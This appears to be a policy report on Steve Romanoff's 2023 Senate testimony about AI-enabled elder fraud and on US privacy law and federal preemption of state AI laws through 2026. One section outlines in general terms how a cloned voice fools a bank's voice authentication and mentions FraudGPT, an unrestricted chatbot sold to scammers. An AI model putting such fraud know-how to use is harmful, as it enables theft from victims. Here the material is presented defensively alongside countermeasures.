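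One such program, FraudGPT, is a chatbot without safety limits that sells for $200 a month to $1,700 a year. But scammers may not need it. Consumer Reports assessed voice-cloning products from six companies in March 2025 and found that most lacked meaningful safeguards against misuse, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. Requiring safeguards in ordinary commercial tools could therefore stop more fraud than Romanoff's picture of specialized criminal software suggests, at least until scammers switched to programs like FraudGPT.

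Romanoff praised Biden's executive order, then two weeks old, as a step in the right direction. He listed its instructions to the Commerce Department on tracing where content comes from, marking and detecting AI-made material, and stopping AI systems from producing sexual images of children. The order asked the department to report on the available methods for doing these things and then write guidance, but his summary made it sound as if Commerce would do them itself. The order also provided for guidance on how federal agencies should label their own content. NIST published the report in November 2024, two months before Trump revoked the order.

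Ferraro, a lawyer and former Homeland Security official, still recommended detection tools in 2026, along with provenance records, which are attached to a file and describe how it was made. He also advised people to look for distorted hands and mismatched earrings. That advice is becoming less reliable, and Winters pointed to a leading deepfake expert who no longer trusts his own eyes. Romanoff told senators in 2023 that most people could not tell AI-made content from human work, and his main recommendation did not depend on their ability to do so.

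### A cloned voice at the bank

Some banks verify callers by comparing their voices with stored measurements of the customer's voice. In his written testimony, Romanoff said criminals had used cloned voices to break into such a system. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about this, Romanoff instead described a reporter who had broken into their own account. The reporter's experiment shows that the check can fail, but not that criminals were exploiting it.

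Suppose a thief wants to get into a customer's bank account and takes a few seconds of the customer's speech from an online video. One part of the voice-cloning system extracts features such as tone and accent, another uses them to generate the words the bank expects, and a third turns the result into sound. The bank's software accepts the recording because the clone reproduces the features the software measures.

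Romanoff proposed requiring several kinds of proof of identity, with voice as at most one. The bank could also send a code to the customer's phone. If a clone passes the voice check nine times in ten, and thieves have the right phone in one case in a hundred, fewer than one attempt in a hundred will succeed, assuming the two checks fail independently. They do not if the thief calls the customer, poses as the bank and asks for the code, so Romanoff also told people to be suspicious of calls from their bank.

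More checks at the bank would not have protected Schildhorn, because he would have passed them all and handed over the money himself. Blumenthal asked what someone at home could do. Romanoff recommended that families agree on a password and keep it out of email, and said he did not know of a product that could authenticate a relative's voice. A password costs nothing and works no matter how good voice clones become. *Statement of Steve Weisman J.D* (Weisman, 2023) also recommends a safe word, as the FBI now does.

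The weakness of a test question is that frightened people forget to ask it. Schildhorn said that expecting a parent to think of one while their child seems to be hurt and in jail was "a lot to ask". He wanted bank tellers to question customers who make unusual cash withdrawals. He could not have withdrawn $9,000 from a cash machine, so a teller would have had a real chance of stopping him.

### Fraud detection and bias

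Braun was more interested in using AI against fraud, and Romanoff agreed that no human could process the amount of data involved. But he added that card companies can stop a suspicious payment because they stand between the buyer and the seller, while it is unclear who should step in when a scammer deals directly with a victim. Braun then asked whether similar methods would work in his Medicare fraud bill. Romanoff saw a possible use, but noted that health data come under different privacy rules and said he would have to read the bill.

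Romanoff's main concern about fraud detection systems was bias. Companies had paid fines for lending decisions based on zip codes or name suffixes. A fraud detector trained on such decisions would reproduce their bias and apply it to every account. Hiring software can reproduce bias in the same way.

The harm can be large even when a detector seems accurate. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and that a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 999 honest payments, about eleven for each fraud it catches. If the training data is biased, a large share of those 999 could come from a few neighborhoods, whose residents would have their payments blocked repeatedly.

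Ekin (2023) was more hopeful in *Written Testimony of Dr. Tahir Ekin*. He wanted banks, technology companies and agencies to share data for training detectors, and older people to help design them. He acknowledged false alarms and privacy as problems but did not discuss biased data in detail. Romanoff added, in answer to Gillibrand, that detectors go out of date without a constant supply of new data, and that agencies relying on them still have to train human investigators.

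### Definitions, Section 230 and elections

One of the two legal questions Romanoff left open was what counts as synthetic media. A definition that includes every altered image or recording would cover most edited photographs, while one limited to wholly AI-made content would miss a real video with a few changed words. Even a perfect definition would miss some deception, since a scammer can play a genuine recording of a grandchild crying. A law against the deception itself avoids part of this problem, but a labelling rule needs a definition.

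The other question was the role of Section 230, the 1996 provision that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post on it. If a scammer posts a deepfake of a celebrity recommending an investment, the victim can sue the scammer but usually not the platform. The protection does not extend to federal criminal law or to content the company helps create. A platform might therefore lose the protection if its own AI tool generated the video, but courts had not settled the matter in 2023. Romanoff called Section 230 an area for consideration and took no position on changing it.

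Plaintiffs have since looked for ways around Section 230. In April 2026 the Consumer Federation of America sued Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook, alleging among other things that Meta had misled users about its safeguards. Section 230 is a weaker defense against claims about a company's own statements than against claims about what its users posted.

Romanoff wanted Congress to set uniform definitions. He told the committee that states would otherwise create "a patchwork of definitions, standards, and enforcement" that criminals could exploit. Uniform definitions would help companies that have to label content, but they would do less against scammers, who ignore labelling rules and often operate from abroad. Weisman thought existing criminal law was sufficient. When Senator Mark Kelly asked whether Congress should make unsuccessful scams a crime, Weisman replied that attempted extortion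 already was one. The police response to Schildhorn suggests that it was harder to get anyone to investigate.

Romanoff did not mention elections in his testimony. He said deepfakes could mislead the public and manipulate opinions, but he was describing risks to older adults. In his talk two weeks earlier, he had listed bills on elections and deepfakes among those attracting the most attention.

### The committee's return to the subject in 2026

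Congress has acted on one of the crimes Romanoff warned about, the use of fake nude images for extortion. The Take It Down Act covers both publishing such images and threatening to publish them. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not cover cloned voices in calls like the one Schildhorn received.

An FTC rule from April 2024 prohibits impersonating a business or a government body. The FTC has proposed extending it to impersonating individuals, which would cover a scammer who poses as someone's son. Ferraro still described the extension as a proposal in July 2026.

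The committee held another hearing on July 29, 2026. The Senate Special Committee on Aging's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) lists Ferraro, Winters and an executive from the American Bankers Association among the witnesses. Scott (2026), the Florida Republican who now chairs the committee, said AI had "lowered the barrier to entry for criminals", much as Romanoff had argued. Staff from both parties published their report the same day, though the committee did not formally adopt it.

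LeadingAge (2026) summarized the proposals at the hearing, which included several of Romanoff's: better detection, disclosure of AI-made content, and coordination among agencies. He had told Gillibrand that AI fraud crosses several agencies' jurisdictions. Staff now counted at least 13 federal agencies with a role in fighting scams and recommended a single reporting website and a national strategy led by the FBI. They also endorsed the NO FAKES Act, which would let people sue over unauthorized AI replicas of their voice or likeness and would make platforms liable for knowingly hosting them. Staff argued that prosecutors had to rely on wire fraud laws not designed for AI, whereas Weisman had considered the existing laws adequate.

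The larger change from Romanoff's program was more attention to stopping payments. Senators and witnesses proposed that banks intervene when customers withdraw or transfer large sums, as Schildhorn had suggested in 2023. Romanoff had proposed ways to verify a caller or an account holder, but nothing to help a victim the scammer had already persuaded.

An FBI program offers some evidence that intervention at this stage can work. Since January 2024, agents in Operation Level Up have used fraud complaints to find and contact people in the middle of cryptocurrency scams. By the end of 2025 they had reached more than 8,100 victims, 77% of whom did not know they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that this saved them over $511 million, although nobody can know exactly how much they would otherwise have sent.

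## Privacy law and federal preemption of state AI laws, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, Romanoff warned senators about a patchwork of state rules, a concern the Technology Project had raised in its June letter to the Commerce Department. The letter described a growing number of state AI laws and recommended a comprehensive federal privacy law. BPC linked the two subjects partly because state privacy laws already restricted the data that AI systems could process.

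### Privacy as groundwork for AI rules

Machine learning systems often learn from personal data, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law on how businesses may collect and use such data. The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) argued that such a law would help ensure that developers obtain training and testing data appropriately. It would also set rules for the personal data that finished systems process. BPC listed the privacy law first among its recommendations but did not ask Congress to delay AI rules until a privacy law passed.

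In its 2024 response to the Senate roadmap, the Bipartisan Policy Center also raised liability, warning that every AI system would face legal questions once in use unless Congress dealt with policy problems in the "technology stack" that enables AI. A stack is the set of layers under a product. For software that ranks job applicants, the layers include a collection of résumés, a model trained on them, and the vendor's program. If someone gathered the résumés unlawfully, the employer that buys the software may also be buying a legal defect it cannot see. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models it had built with users' pictures. A single federal rule on collecting data would make such defects easier to check for.

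A privacy law would still leave many liability questions open, including who pays when a tool uses lawfully collected data to discriminate and whether developers may train on copyrighted books. State privacy laws also commonly exempt public information, and much of the training data for chatbots comes from public web pages. A federal law with the same exemption would therefore regulate hiring software more than general-purpose models.

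BPC also warned in 2023 that strict limits on data could make it harder to test for bias. An employer can discover that its hiring software favors men only if it knows which applicants are women. A law that made companies delete such details quickly would protect applicants' privacy but also hide the discrimination. BPC asked lawmakers to be careful but proposed no wording. One solution would be to let companies keep sensitive data but use it only for bias tests.

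Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted Congress to write AI rules separately. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) told a House working group on privacy that Congress could not do everything at once and that a single comprehensive measure might fail. He also thought rules should address AI systems' outputs rather than their inputs. This is nearly the opposite of BPC's reasoning, since training data is one of the main inputs.

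The record in Congress favors Thierer on tactics, because lawmakers have repeatedly failed to pass a privacy law and AI rules that had to wait for one could wait a long time. But a separate AI law that required bias tests would still have to specify what data companies could use for them.

The SECURE Data Act is House Republicans' recent attempt at a national privacy standard. When a House panel debated a Republican-led draft in 2026, supporters presented it as an extension of the nearly two dozen state privacy laws, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. Opponents called it a weak framework that favored companies. The argument over privacy is also about preemption, because some people would lose protection if a weak federal law replaced stronger state ones.

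### The state patchwork

In its 2023 letter, the Bipartisan Policy Center cited several state and local laws. New York City required bias audits of hiring tools, Illinois regulated AI analysis of video interviews, and Maryland had a similar law for face recognition. Colorado restricted algorithms in insurance. California required companies to assess whether online products could harm children. BPC argued that when such laws diverge, developers struggle to design a product that complies with all of them, and officials find it harder to take joint enforcement action against a company whose duties vary by state. It wanted more "clarity and consistency" across American jurisdictions and, where possible, with friendly countries.

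The state laws in these examples differ more than they conflict, because they cover different activities and a company could obey all of them at once. BPC did not identify a case in which complying with one state's law meant breaking another's. The burden it described was real, but it came mainly from having to learn and document many separate duties.

That burden has grown. In October 2023 slides from the Bipartisan Policy Center, Romanoff counted more than 190 AI bills in 31 states that year. Of those bills, 29 had passed at least one legislative chamber. Deepfakes were the most common subject, and Romanoff called deepfake bills the most likely to pass. Six of the 37 had passed, but that is 16%, barely above the 15% of all AI bills that had passed at least one chamber, so his claim means little unless those six had become law.

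By mid-2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. This is about seven times the 2023 figure, although people who track bills disagree about what counts as an AI bill. Most never take effect. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 bills and 131 enacted laws (12%) in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

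### Ways to make the rules consistent

Congress can preempt state law with a ceiling, which blocks state rules on a subject even if they are stricter than the federal one, or with a floor, which overrides weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in place. States can reach consistency without Congress by adopting the same text, as they did with the Uniform Commercial Code. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, explained that a moratorium differs from all of these because it pauses state authority without requiring a federal standard.

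A state could copy New York City's hiring law, which requires audits of AI screening tools, notice to applicants and a chance to request an alternative process, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress*. At the same time, Congress could require only that employers test the tools themselves.

| Approach | Effect on the state's law | Duties of an employer with staff in every state |
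|---|---|---|
| Federal ceiling | The audit, notice and alternative process lapse | The federal test everywhere |
| Federal floor | All three remain, because they are stricter | The federal test everywhere, and the three extra duties in this state |
| Matching state laws, without a federal rule | It remains if other states copy it | The same duties everywhere, if every state adopts and interprets the text alike |
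| Moratorium, without a federal rule | Nobody can enforce it for now | No duties specific to AI hiring tools |

A ceiling gives the employer the most certainty, but in this example applicants lose the most under it. If Congress adopted New York's requirements, however, applicants everywhere would gain them. How much people lose or gain from preemption therefore depends mainly on the federal rule that comes with it.

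Romanoff does not appear to have endorsed any of these approaches for AI. He supported a national privacy law and uniform definitions of synthetic media, and he noted in his October 2023 slides that separate federal and state procedures and standards "can cause issues". These positions favor a larger federal role, but Congress could define synthetic media nationally and still let states punish its misuse more severely. His known statements do not show whether he would have supported overriding stricter state laws.

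### The moratorium and the executive order

The House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget package. A five-year compromise in the Senate failed to win support, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected that Congress could not block the states until it passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. BPC differed with her on much else but also wanted federal privacy protection.

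The budget process had let supporters avoid the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold. They next tried the annual defense bill, but Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded it was not the best place for preemption. Reason (2025) named Republican opponents in both chambers and described 60 votes for a separate preemption bill as unlikely.

In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws certain money from BEAD, the federal broadband grant program (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Trump's advisers were to ask Congress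 for a law preempting state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and state procurement (DC Journal, *AI regulatory governance in 2026*). In March 2026, the White House released a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that such an order cannot do so by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement that would support such a case by describing laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted to the extent that they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC cannot preempt state law, and in any case a policy statement would not bind a judge.

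Colorado's 2024 act placed duties on companies that used AI for important decisions, including hiring. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026, before any court ruled. The new law relies on notice and, in EPIC's view, removes many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have encouraged the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it.

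### From a three-year ban to a narrower bill

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft offering federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered almost nothing in return, while Trahan had wanted stronger oversight. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft a true bipartisan compromise and said that everyone hated it.

For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would not have blocked laws on the use of models, according to Mollenkamp in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. A state could therefore still have made employers audit hiring tools, but it might not have been able to tell vendors how to train the models in those tools. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish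 summaries of their training data. The draft would thus have removed a rule for the layer that BPC had wanted Congress to address.

Trahan's office also said the draft would "federalize" California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety advocacy group, objected that this would turn the existing floor for state laws into a ceiling. ARI had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state.

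On July 23 the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models above the computing threshold in Biden's order. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, enforce general laws and set rules for their own purchases. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the clause's targets, but the word "new" makes its effect on existing laws less clear.

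According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the draft's broader preemption. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Carson welcomed some revisions but still objected to the preemption clause. ARI also complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

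The FRONTIER Act would do little about the patchwork of state and local laws BPC described in 2023. New York City's hiring law, the interview laws in Illinois and Maryland, and Colorado's insurance rules govern uses of AI, and California's design law protects children. The bill would leave these subjects to the states.

### The case for and against preemption

Developers offer the same AI model across the country and cannot realistically train a different one for each state, so a California rule on training affects people in Ohio, who have no vote in California. Thierer made this argument against a 2024 California safety bill, which the governor vetoed. He added that state bills define terms such as "high-risk" and "consequential decisions" inconsistently, and that many even differ on what counts as AI.

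The cost of compliance also falls hardest on small companies. If ten states each required a different $50,000 audit, the $500,000 total would hardly matter to Google but could consume much of a startup's budget. Some Democrats who favor regulation support preemption. Polis asked Congress for a national approach when he signed Colorado's act. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which opposed the moratorium, accepted that preemption would in principle make rules more consistent and compliance simpler.

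CCIA's estimate of the financial benefit is less persuasive. Its chief economist calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast noted that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. State laws could also speed up adoption if they made customers trust AI more.

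The main argument against preemption is that Congress may take power from the states and then fail to use it. Carson pointed out that state lawmakers had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled, and the history of federal privacy legislation supports him. A weak federal rule could also stay in place for years while AI changes, because replacing it would take another act of Congress. Different state laws let lawmakers compare results before choosing a national rule.

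Earlier laws offer only limited support for a broad ban on state AI laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that past preemption laws were mostly bipartisan and partial, and that differences among state laws had seldom been enough to justify preemption. The Center for American Progress recommended the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a federal baseline and lets states go further. Cars are an imperfect comparison, though, because the act lets only California write its own emission standards for new cars, which other states may then copy.

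The argument for a single rule is strongest for the development of large models and weakest for their use. An employer that already adapts to each state's minimum wage and leave laws can adapt its hiring process too. The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group, argued for a middle course in which federal law preempts state laws on a specific AI issue when Congress sets a national approach to that issue. This would avoid the gap that a moratorium creates, but Congress could still replace a strong state rule with a weak one.

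### BPC after Romanoff

BPC returned to the subject in late 2025 with *Eight Considerations to Shape the Future of AI Governance*. Romanoff had left by then, so the piece reflects his successors' views. According to the excerpts in Longterm Wiki's *Bipartisan Policy Center notes*, BPC's first point was that "preemption debates will hinge on federal standards". BPC observed that many senators had objected to the moratorium both for its length and for offering no replacement for state laws.

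According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the piece, BPC recommended limited preemption together with clear standards on privacy, impact assessments, transparency and enforcement, and wanted any moratorium to define its scope, duration and exceptions. Privacy and impact assessments had been central to the 2023 letter, but the piece went further than the earlier call for consistency by openly discussing when preemption could work. BPC's emphasis on a replacement for state laws also addresses a concern raised in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that the fight over preemption risks overshadowing the federal framework.

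Romanoff does not appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium, Trump's order or the FRONTIER Act since joining ACM. ACM's technology policy committees are made up of its members and speak for the association, so their statements would not show his personal view.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive. She has not yet published the revised text. The version introduced in July remains in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will expire with the current Congress unless it passes first.

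A federal floor would answer Carson's main objection, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law requires an annual audit and an incident report within 15 days, while a state requires a report within three days and no audit. If a court compares the laws as a whole, it could reasonably favor either. If it compares them duty by duty, companies have to meet the state's deadline and complete the federal audit.

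Companies would therefore get less uniformity than they have asked for, which could lose the bill Republican votes. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump has asked for a single standard in place of fifty state regimes, and he could veto a bill that lets the stricter state regimes continue.
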